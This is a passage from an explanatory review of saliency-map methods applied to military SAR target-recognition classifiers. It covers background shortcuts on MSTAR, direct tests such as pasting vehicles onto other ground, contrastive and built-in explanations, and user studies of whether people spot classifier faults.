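Li and colleagues measured the background's share of the score for the correct class with Shapley values, the rule that SHAP uses to divide a score among regions. They used three regions (vehicle, shadow and background), so eight versions of each image are enough for an exact calculation. They filled hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black, because black would look much like a shadow.

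They tested eight networks on MSTAR. Four of them show the range:

| Network | Background | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

The background had a larger share than the vehicle in four of the eight networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most accurate of the eight, gave the background the largest share, so a buyer who chose by test score would have picked the network that depended most on the background.

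The same rule also applies to the accuracies that Belloni and colleagues measured. The network gives every entirely black image the same label, so its accuracy on them is about 10%. Dividing the remaining 88 points gives the vehicle 47%, the background 38% and the shadow 15%, which is close to the result for A-ConvNet. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies used different networks, fillings and scores, though both fillings are unlike real ground.

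Li and colleagues also looked for the cue itself. One candidate is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the background, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{\bar m_{\text{vehicle}}}{\bar m_{\text{background}}}$$

In MSTAR, the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the ground's differs between vehicle types but is about the same in each type's training and test images, so a network can use it to narrow down the label. A vehicle with an average brightness of 100 on ground with an average of 20 has a ratio of 14 decibels. Li and colleagues rescaled the backgrounds' brightness to give every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels. The background's share fell, which supports their explanation. It stayed substantial in the networks with many weights, and they think these networks had also memorised the texture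 of the ground.

For A-ConvNet, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four types with the lowest ratios, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise raised the score for the correct label, on average over the combinations. A map that highlighted the vehicle as support for one of those labels would have shown its effect with the wrong sign.

### Where Grad-CAM found the background

Supporters of saliency maps hope the maps will expose faults like this, and the best example on military imagery comes from Heiligers and Huizing (2018). Shaya reports that they applied Grad-CAM to an MSTAR network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. An accuracy test on MSTAR could not have exposed this, because the backgrounds in the test images match those in the training images.

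Several circumstances may have helped. Grad-CAM responds to the network's weights in randomisation tests and doesn't trace edges as guided backpropagation does. Its coarse grid matters much less for telling whether the highlight falls on the vehicle or on the ground. The finding also concerned whole vehicle types, so it did not depend on a single image. Finally, a bias towards bright areas, like the one the watermark experiment revealed, could explain a highlight on a bright vehicle more easily than one on dull ground.

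Heiligers and Huizing also experimented with masked images, and got 97.2% accuracy from the vehicle alone and 77.0% from the shadow alone. These figures don't confirm what Grad-CAM showed. Shaya lists their work among attempts to reduce the bias by training on cut-out vehicles, and the accuracy of a network trained that way shows only that the vehicle contains enough information to classify it. If the original network had instead reached these figures on masked images, they would be evidence against the maps, since a network that needed the background for six types could hardly reach 97.2% without it.

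Belloni and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that other networks depended strongly on the background in the same collection of images. This makes the Grad-CAM result believable, but it does not show that the maps picked out the right six types. Testing that would require swapping the backgrounds for each type in turn and checking whether accuracy fell for those six and held up for the other four. It would also help to know how often Grad-CAM highlights ground around a vehicle that the network ignores, because Grad-CAM can highlight places that do not affect the score.

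### Maps that cleared the classifier

Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), of the German radar institute Fraunhofer FHR, studied the same collection and came to the opposite conclusion. In *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, they write that their network uses only information from the target and that "the clutter plays no role in it". The institute says the heat maps validate its networks.

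Both conclusions could be correct, because they concern different networks. Belloni and colleagues found that a version of their network trained without randomly shifted copies of the images seemed to rely more on the background. But the background received at least 27% of the credit in all eight networks that Li and colleagues tested, so a network that didn't use it at all would be unusual.

Saliency maps can make an important background easy to miss because they split its contribution across many regions. Suppose the background contributes 30 points to a score and the vehicle contributes 40, and the software has cut the background into 60 regions and the vehicle into 4. If the points are spread evenly within each, every background region gets 0.5 and every vehicle region gets 10. On a normalised map, the vehicle is full red and the background is barely visible at 5% of the scale, although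 it supplied 43% of the total. LIME and SHAP can both produce this picture even when their calculations are correct. Li and colleagues treated the background as one region for much the same reason, arguing that values for single pixels do not reflect the overall effect of a region.

Occlusion also has a problem with radar backgrounds, because one patch of grass can carry the same information as another. Shaya's frames show that this information is spread widely, so covering one small patch removes little that isn't available elsewhere in the image.

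Belloni and colleagues' results appear to include a real example of a misleading map. They rotated and shifted the images so that every vehicle lay in the same position, then slid an 11-by-11-pixel black square over all the images of one vehicle type and recorded the share of correct labels at each position. For the 2S1, accuracy fell most when the square hid the raised part towards the rear or the very front of the vehicle. Anyone looking at that map would conclude that the network recognised the howitzer by its turret and its front. Yet when they hid the whole background in the earlier test, accuracy on the 2S1 fell from 97% to 4%. The two results come from separately trained networks of the same design, and black filling may exaggerate the fall. Even so, the map shows no sign that recognition depended on the background.

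The same procedure did show the network relying on the background for two wheeled vehicles, the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70. Covering the ground reduced accuracy more than covering the vehicle. The map for the ZIL showed no critical area. Belloni and colleagues suggest either that several parts can replace one another or that "ZIL" is the network's fallback label. These maps are better than the usual overlay in that each value is a measured change in accuracy over many images. An operator would still need to know that the procedure covers only one small patch at a time.

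### Other studies of military imagery

Few studies of military sensors do more than inspect the saliency maps. The most thorough is *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It applied nine attribution methods to six networks trained on simulated radar images of ten military vehicle types. The networks correctly labelled 87% to 94% of real radar images.

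Bauer and colleagues measured faithfulness on 400 images. The software changes random sets of pixels, adds up the attributions in each set, and calculates how well these totals correlate with the changes in the class score. The results depended heavily on the combination of method and network. Deconvolution appeared faithful only on the two EfficientNets. Plain gradients did badly on all six networks. Feature ablation, which replaces small blocks of the image and records the drop in the score, did well on all six. However, the faithfulness test favors this method because it measures nearly the same thing.

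Bauer and colleagues also measured whether the highlights fell on the vehicle or on its shadow. In maps for VGG16, they fell clearly more on the vehicle, while in maps for MnasNet, a much smaller network, the difference was less clear. They infer that VGG16 relies more on the vehicle. They sensibly don't count a highlight on the vehicle as a sign that a map is good, but their inference about VGG16 still depends on the maps being faithful, and their own tests found that faithfulness varied widely.

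Shadows are a particular difficulty for saliency maps. Bauer and colleagues warn that many of their methods use a black image as the baseline and so assign no importance to shadows. They recommend deconvolution, plain gradients or gradient times input instead, but gradient times input is a poor choice because it also assigns no importance to black pixels. *Exploring the Explainability of SAR Target Classification Using Shap Method* examines the same problem by running SHAP with different baseline values on radar targets.

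In one example from Sandia, all nine maps of an M35 cargo truck had a bright dot at what seems to be the tip of the vehicle. Their agreement is weak evidence that the network relies on that spot, because several of the methods use the same gradient or fill removed pixels with black, and any method that multiplies by pixel brightness would highlight a strong reflection there. Blacking out the spot in the image and rerunning the network would be a quick check.

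Elsewhere, researchers have mostly judged saliency maps by eye. Raytheon did this with its aircraft maps, as did Wijeratne and colleagues with their display for officers. The developers of Digital Shield report no measure of faithfulness. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran randomisation tests on sonar images, but the images showed marine debris, not mines, and part of the scoring was by eye.

*LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, by Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, proposes an interpretability metric for recognition systems that may encounter types of vehicle not in their training data. If a system acts on such a metric, an unfaithful explanation could lead to a wrong decision even if nobody looks at the map.

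Buhrmester, Muench, Bulatov and Arens (2026) are more doubtful. In *Evaluating Explainability in Safety-Critical ATR Systems*, they evaluated explanations made after training. According to PulseAugur's *AI explainability methods insufficient for safety-critical systems, study finds*, they found spurious explanations and maps that were unstable when the input changed, and they call for explanations grounded in causes and in the physics of the sensor. A map's instability is a fault only if the classifier kept using the same features when the input changed.

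### Shortcuts that have no place in the image

The background is the easiest shortcut to see in a saliency map, because it lies outside the vehicle. The signal-to-clutter ratio is harder to see because it compares the vehicle's brightness with the ground's. A faithful map might highlight either or both, and nobody could tell from the colours that the network was comparing them.

Shaya's remaining experiments, on the radar's downward viewing angle, point to a shortcut that may be harder still. This angle changes the length of shadows, the displacement of raised parts and the pattern of bright dots. Shaya trained networks on images from some of ATRNet-STAR's four angles and tested them at the others, with 230 training images of each vehicle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles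 did not help.

Shaya then imitated a reference library with gaps by including training images at the test angle for thirty vehicle types but not for ten others. When the other training images came from 15° and the test was at 60°, accuracy on the ten missing types fell to 9.0%, from 22.4% when no type had training images from 60°. The network labeled 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of the thirty types in the library, while random guessing would have done so for 75%.

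The network seems to have learned that an image taken from 60° must show one of the vehicles that appeared at 60° in its training images. The vehicle's own echoes carry evidence of the angle, as do its shadow and the ground. Suppose the library has no steep-angle images of a certain launcher, and the classifier labels a steep-angle image of it "lorry". A saliency map might highlight the vehicle and be perfectly faithful, since the pixels there did raise the score for "lorry". But the map would not show that they raised it partly because they looked like a view from above.

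This fault has a remedy that doesn't need a map. The system has the angle at which the radar took each image and the angles of its reference images for each vehicle. Shaya suggests comparing these angles for every candidate label and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

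## Direct tests of what a classifier depends on

An engineer can often find out what a classifier depends on without a saliency map, by changing one thing in the image, running the classifier again and checking whether the label changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing on some questions, recommend testing the model directly. They argue that once a user has stated exactly which change matters, running the model many times can beat many attribution methods. Their experiments don't compare the two fairly, because repeated runs of the model, 20 for each feature, supplied the correct answers that the attributions had to predict.

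The recommendation also rests on a theorem. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score stays constant when a feature varies within a range of width $\delta$, or changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range. The test tries $n$ random values and answers "sensitive" if any of them changes the score. It never gives a false alarm. If the score's slope is never steeper than $L$, the chance of catching a sensitive model is, in the worst case,

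$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

A score that moves by $\varepsilon$ and back must do so over a stretch of at least $2\varepsilon/L$, and each random value has a chance of landing in that stretch. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the chance is 0.4 per run, so five runs detect 92% of sensitive models. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would require roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detection.

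An operator usually has a narrower question, such as whether the classifier would give the same label if the object were on different ground. The test can then treat the whole background as a single variable, and a few dozen runs may be enough. However, the guarantee no longer applies, because a test of 20 backgrounds can leave out one that would have changed the label.

### Moving the vehicle to other ground

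In an invented example, two classifiers label the same radar image "launcher", and both saliency maps highlight the vehicle. An engineer cuts out the vehicle with its radar shadow, pastes it onto 20 other backgrounds and runs both classifiers on the new images. Classifier A keeps the label in 19 cases and classifier B in 6.

The counts favor classifier A, although the overlays gave no reason to prefer either one. If the 20 backgrounds are a fair sample of the ground in the area, 95% confidence intervals put A's long-run success rate at about 76–99% and B's at about 15–52%. If all six of B's successes came on bare earth, B probably relies on that background as a shortcut.

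The test doesn't show that the label is correct. Classifier A would also keep its label if it had mistaken a crane's boom for a launch tube, or if it called every unclear image a launcher. To rule out the second possibility, the engineer can run the classifier on the 20 backgrounds, first empty and then with a known lorry pasted in. Recording the score also helps, because it can fall from 91% to 52% without changing the label.

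Testing a classifier on 20 backgrounds takes 20 extra runs, or about 0.6 seconds at the 35 images per second reported for Digital Shield. Preparing the backgrounds and an accurate outline of the vehicle takes far more work.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, ran this kind of test on the whole MSTAR test set. They kept each vehicle and its shadow and replaced everything else with ground recorded by the same sensor. They then retrained the networks to respond similarly to both images in a pair, one original and one with a blank or noise-filled background.

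| Network | Accuracy on original images | Fall with new backgrounds | Fall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 97.9% | 47.6 points | 0.9 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 48.9 | 0.5 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 69.7 | −0.1 |
| ResNet18 | 98.4% | 56.7 | 1.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 72.7 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 64.8 | 3.7 |

Retraining lowered accuracy on the original images by at most 1.3 points, but it didn't remove every dependence on the ground. Brightening the background by 3 decibels still lowered the accuracy of the last three networks in the table by between 17.5 and 21.5 points.

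Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, made the same kind of swap using 175 patches of ground that included roads, trees and car parks, and accuracy fell to 50–60%. Training on varied backgrounds brought it back above 90%. They used separate patches for training and testing, so the networks could not have memorised the patches they were tested on.

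A change made to test a classifier can easily affect more than the tester intended. In another test by Geng and colleagues, a network scored 97.2% on image files in which some vehicle types had much brighter backgrounds than others, and 65.3% on versions of the test images with balanced contrast. They attribute the drop to the background's brightness, and they are probably right. But rebalancing an image also alters the vehicle's pixels, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the background.

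### Seams, shadows and outlines

Pasting can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. A loose outline carries a strip of the original ground into every new image, so a classifier that relies on that ground may keep its label. A tight outline can cut off faint echoes or leave a hard edge in the speckle, which may lower the score of a classifier that does recognise the vehicle. The retrained networks in the table were trained on images with similar cut edges, so they may have learned to ignore the edges as well as the ground. The edges may therefore account for some of the ordinary networks' drop.

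Shadows are harder to fake. A 3-metre vehicle casts an 11-metre shadow at a downward angle of 15°, but one of only about 5 metres at 30°. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* notes that the target's own shape in the image distorts too, so trimming the shadow to fit a background recorded at a steeper angle isn't enough. The vehicle's shadow also has to point the same way as the shadows of trees in the new background. And since some pulses bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning, the vehicle's echo keeps a trace of the old ground even when it is pasted onto a new background.

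One useful control is to paste the vehicle onto another patch of its original ground. If the classifier then mislabels the vehicle, the pasting is probably the cause.

Getting the outline is a bigger obstacle at the moment of decision. Peng and colleagues point out that a user is unlikely to have a precise outline, drawn from a model of the vehicle, before identifying the vehicle. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Segmented Randomization*, also describe targets and shadows as hard to isolate because their shapes are irregular. To vary their training images, they instead split each one by brightness, fitting three bell curves to its pixel values. A test could split images the same way, though it would count dim parts of the vehicle as ground.

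### Why a launcher and not a lorry

An operator who hesitates between two labels wants to know what separates them. A contrastive map explains the difference between two class scores instead of one score alone. Suppose the parts of a vehicle contribute these amounts:

| Part | To "launcher" | To "lorry" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wheels | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Tube | 3 | 0 | 3 |

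An ordinary map for "launcher" is brightest on the cab, which does not help distinguish "launcher" from "lorry". The contrastive map is brightest on the tube, and with a two-colour scale it also shows that the wheels count slightly towards "lorry".

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) built maps of this kind on Grad-CAM. Another way is to explain the percentage for a class instead of its raw score. If $p_c$ is the share given to class $c$ and $t$ is the chosen class, the gradient is

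$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t \sum_{c \neq t} p_c \left(\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right)$$

so the map compares the chosen class with every rival, and the closest rivals count most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found that this gives a clear contrast. They also note that the original tests all measured the class probability, which is the quantity the method explains, and included no large comparison with other contrastive methods.

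Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify maps by the question they address. One axis separates "why this class?" from "why this class and not that one?". The other separates single classes, such as "sports car", from groups, such as "car". They propose a metric for each of four kinds of question:

- Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS), for "why a sports car and not a convertible?". It removes the pixels that favour one class over another, and measures how far the other class then pulls ahead.
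- Class group contrastivity (CGC), for "why a sports car and not other cars?". It averages the fall in the class's probability with the mean rise among the rest of its group.
- Pointwise group score (PGS), for "why a car?". It takes the mean fall across all classes in the group.
- Contrastive group score (CGS), for "why a car and not a truck?". It averages the mean fall in one group with the mean rise in the other.

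Each metric blacks out from 10% to 90% of the pixels in order of importance and takes the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better. Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks and three collections of photographs. These are some of the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions (IIA) | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.4 |
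| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.5 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.5 |

IIA, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, came first on every metric in every setting. Three of the four researchers had helped invent it. IIA came third on an older contrastive metric, and the researchers treat this as a fault in that metric, partly because IIA's maps look focused, which is an argument from plausibility. They report that other fillings gave similar trends to black, which is reassuring, but they include no random map for comparison.

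The higher group scores are weak evidence for their further conclusion that groups are easier to explain than single classes. Every group has at least five classes and probabilities add up to at most 1, so the mean fall in probability across a group can't exceed 20%. A PGS of 46 must therefore be on some other scale, and can't safely be compared with a CCS of 25.

The taxonomy is more useful than the ranking. A display could state which question each map addresses and name the rival class. Elisha and colleagues use the second-highest-scoring class in the same group as the rival, while Williamson and colleagues take rivals from the network's mistakes on validation images. For a single radar image, the second-highest-scoring class seems the better default, but an operator should be able to choose another.

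A contrastive map is still an attribution and can be unfaithful, so it also needs a direct test. If the map highlights the tube, the system can hide the tube and check whether "lorry" then scores higher than "launcher". Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, combine contrast with direct testing for images that a network has labelled wrongly. Their software replaces the network's internal features for one part of the image at a time with similar features from correctly labelled images, until the label becomes correct. The features it had to replace show where the mistake came from. The method needs the correct label, so it suits developers more than operators. The patched features also may not match any real image. For radar, *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* proposes adding interference across the whole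 image until the label changes, and tracking how the network's units change during the process.

### Models with the explanation built in

Some networks compute their answer in a form that people can inspect, so explaining it doesn't require a separate calculation. SAIP's stored templates worked this way in the 1990s.

*SAR-BagNet* (2022) describes a network for radar images that scores each small patch separately and averages the patch scores to get the class score. If four patches score 4, 2, 0 and −2 for "launcher", the class score is 1. An engineer can add up the scores of the patches that show the ground and divide by the total number of patches to get the ground's exact contribution to the class score, which no Grad-CAM map provides.

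The patches are 19 pixels wide and the images 100, which gives a map of 82 by 82 cells. Larger patches made the network more accurate but the map less precise. The developers also removed the black border that networks usually add around an image, because bright ground next to the border produced a false edge that the network responded to. SAR-BagNet reached 98.25% accuracy, close to the 99% that modern networks reach on MSTAR, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much accuracy the design loses.

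Exact patch scores don't show what within a patch mattered, and at a resolution of 0.3 metres a patch can cover more than 5 metres, much of a vehicle's length. Normalising the map or dropping negative scores for display would also lose much of the benefit of exact scores.

B-cos networks make every unit's output depend strongly on how well the input matches the unit's weights. For an input $x$ and weights $\hat w$ scaled to length 1, the output is

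$$\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x,\hat w))$$

For any one image, the whole network then reduces to a list of weights, and the class score is the weighted sum of the pixels. *SIC* (2025) presents a proof that these explanations satisfy several axioms of faithfulness.

Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, they may not predict what happens when the image changes, because the weights change with it. Take one unit with $B = 2$, $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (3, 4)$. The output is 5, and the first input contributes 1.8 of it. If that input drops to 0, the output falls to 2.56, a loss of 2.44 rather than 1.8. *SIC* also omits evidence against the class from its maps, as Grad-CAM does.

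On a localisation test, *B-cosification* (2024) reports near-perfect scores for ordinary networks converted to the B-cos design, well ahead of Grad-CAM. Such a test checks whether the map finds the right object, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of what the score depends on. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found competitive accuracy on chest X-rays, but the maps had such severe artefacts that the team considered them unsuitable for clinical use. Evidently, a built-in explanation can be exact but unreadable. The team fixed the artefacts by changing how the network shrinks its feature maps.

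Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. In Chen, Li and colleagues' *This Looks Like That* (2018), the class score combines the similarities to a set of learned prototypes, so a display could show a launch tube beside the tube it resembles from a training image. The network's accuracy was comparable to that of the same kind of network without prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree and needs about a tenth as many. Combining five trees brought accuracy close to that of the best opaque networks on pictures of birds and cars, but requires the user to read all five.

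The network measures similarity between internal features, and in a deep network each feature can draw on a large part of the image. The software then marks a small patch as the match, much as Grad-CAM stretches its coarse grid over a photograph, so a box around the tube could hide a match that depended partly on the ground. An engineer can check for this by changing the ground outside the box and measuring the similarity again. The pair of pictures also doesn't show what makes them similar, which could be shape, brightness or speckle.

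Researchers have also built networks around the parts of a vehicle that scatter radar pulses. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) describes a network that learns these parts without labels, and reports leading accuracy on vehicles and aircraft. In *Interpretable vision mamba for SAR images classification*, Zou, He and colleagues (2026) describe their network's feature maps as "visually understandable". Neither accuracy nor readability is evidence of faithfulness.

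### Before fielding and at the moment of decision

Developers should run most direct tests before fielding, when they have known labels, accurate vehicle outlines and time to check the edited images for seams. They can swap the backgrounds of the whole test set, count the results separately for each vehicle type, and brighten or dim the ground. Shaya's background-only and vehicle-only controls take two extra training runs per setting. Developers would need to repeat the tests each time they retrain the classifier.

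When the decision is made, nobody knows the correct label, and the outline of the vehicle is rough. A system could still paste the vehicle onto 20 backgrounds, hide the part of it that distinguishes the top two labels, and compare the radar's viewing angle with those of its reference images. Repeating the background test with tight, medium and loose outlines would show whether the result depends on how the vehicle was cut out. This would take 60 runs, or under two seconds at 35 images per second.

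A label that fails the test is a reason to send the image to an analyst. If the label passes, the operator needs to know how often wrong labels also pass, which developers can only measure beforehand, using images whose correct labels are known.

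## Whether people detect classifier faults from saliency maps

Direct tests take preparation, so a developer or operator may hope to spot a fault just by looking at the maps. The example of the wolves and the snow made this look easy, but researchers have since tested people on less obvious faults.

### Shortcuts that the viewer doesn't suspect

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut the viewer doesn't know about. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays.

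They trained networks on hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. To check whether a network had learned this shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the cue. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched with each of the cues. This direct test identified the faulty networks without a saliency map.

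They then drew maps with four attribution methods and compared them by structural similarity (SSIM):

- Known cue: how well a faulty network's map of an image with the cue matches an ideal map that highlights only the cue. Higher is better.
- Unknown cue: how similar the maps from a faulty and a sound network are for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because the faulty network's map would give the viewer no warning.
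- False alarm: how similar the two networks' maps are for an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the sound network would look faulty too. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal map.

These are the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag:

| Method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | Sound network and ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
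| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not. The watermark experiment gave similar results with other networks and methods. Guided backpropagation was best at showing a known cue and worst on the other measures, as one would expect from a method that partly copies the image.

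The blurred background was much harder to show, and the known-cue scores for hand X-rays fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. Bare earth around a vehicle is probably more like the blur than the tag.

The unknown-cue measure is difficult to interpret. By the researchers' rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps from faulty and sound networks looked rather different even without the tag. But two sound networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and none of the measures compares such a pair. A viewer who has only one network's map also can't make the comparison.

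### Ratings from 200 people

In the same paper, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

They saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations. One was a SmoothGrad map, and another was a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the output. The third, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag", and illustrates with example images. The median ratings were:

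| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No explanation led people who had not been warned to reject the faulty classifiers. Among people who had been warned, only TCAV brought the median rating below the midpoint of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues say this success is limited to visible cues.

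They conclude that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't know about the cue, though the ratings are slightly more favourable than that. Without a warning, each explanation lowered the median rating of faulty classifiers from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, and SmoothGrad left the rating of sound ones at 4. But a median of 3 means that at least half the ratings of faulty classifiers were still neutral or favourable, so the maps are a poor safeguard.

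TCAV also requires someone to think of the right concept. A developer who never tests "bare earth" gets no score for it, and in the researchers' separate tests the scores for other concepts did not reveal the shortcut. For saliency maps, the researchers recommend choosing images that contain the suspected cue and drawing the map for the class associated with that cue. A developer investigating the bare-earth classifier would therefore need pictures with bare earth and their maps for "launcher". Given the false alarms, the developer would still need to test directly whether the classifier relied on any ground that the map highlighted.

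### A machine in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores like these are hard to interpret. In a simple example, maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, almost as high as the ideal maps' 1.000.

They replaced the human viewer with a detector, a second classifier trained to tell from a single explanation whether a network was faulty or sound. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on computer-generated shapes. They trained the detector on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30. Using integrated gradients maps, the detector was right 72–83% of the time on flat shapes and 99–100% on three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

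The maps therefore contained information about the shortcut, but the result conflicts less with the user study than it seems to. The detector had been trained on maps from 70 networks with the same cue, so it was not detecting an unknown cue. It also didn't need the maps to highlight the cue. On images of other classes without the cue, it was still right at least 98% of the time for three-dimensional shapes, so it must have picked up some side effect of the faulty training. Cardozo and colleagues write that people often can't perceive this information, but they didn't test this on people.

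A developer could in principle build such a detector for vehicle classifiers, but would have to guess which shortcuts to plant and then train many networks with each one. Swapping the image backgrounds would be a much easier way to test for a suspected dependence on the ground.

### Ability, trust and metrics

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested whether some kinds of map help people more than others. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to see maps made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They estimated how often the classifier, a ResNet-50, was right about that class, and judged which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

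| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

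The three kinds of measure did not agree. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of accuracy, but trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods, and guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical metrics. On single photographs, Grad-CAM's lead was significant over LIME but not over guided backpropagation. These gains were all small and may partly reflect the display, because the photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind LIME's and absent from guided backpropagation's.

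The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then misjudged more than a third of the photographs. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50 was right about 77% of the time. If it was equally accurate here, someone who ignored the maps and marked every label as correct would have misjudged only about 23% of the photographs.

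Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. Using it there would be risky because its maps change little with the label.

The study also tested whether the metrics predicted people's performance. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates for LIME. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced these associations.

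### Agreeing with wrong labels

A saliency map can also make people worse at catching errors. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found some harm. Several studies found that maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making their decisions more accurate.

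An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 labels, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |
| With maps | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |

Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the analyst now accepts 70% of the wrong labels instead of 40%, which is much worse if a wrong label could lead to an attack.

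Three well-known studies in the review had mixed results:

- Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that maps did not help people decide whether a label fitted an everyday photograph. For similar dog breeds in images altered to fool the classifier, maps made people less accurate. Müller suggests that participants who didn't know the breeds simply followed the classifier.
- In the 2022 study known as HIVE, maps could lead people to accept wrong labels. In another task, participants saw four maps for one image, with the class names hidden, and had to pick the right class. They did better than the 25% expected from guessing, which is a very weak comparison.
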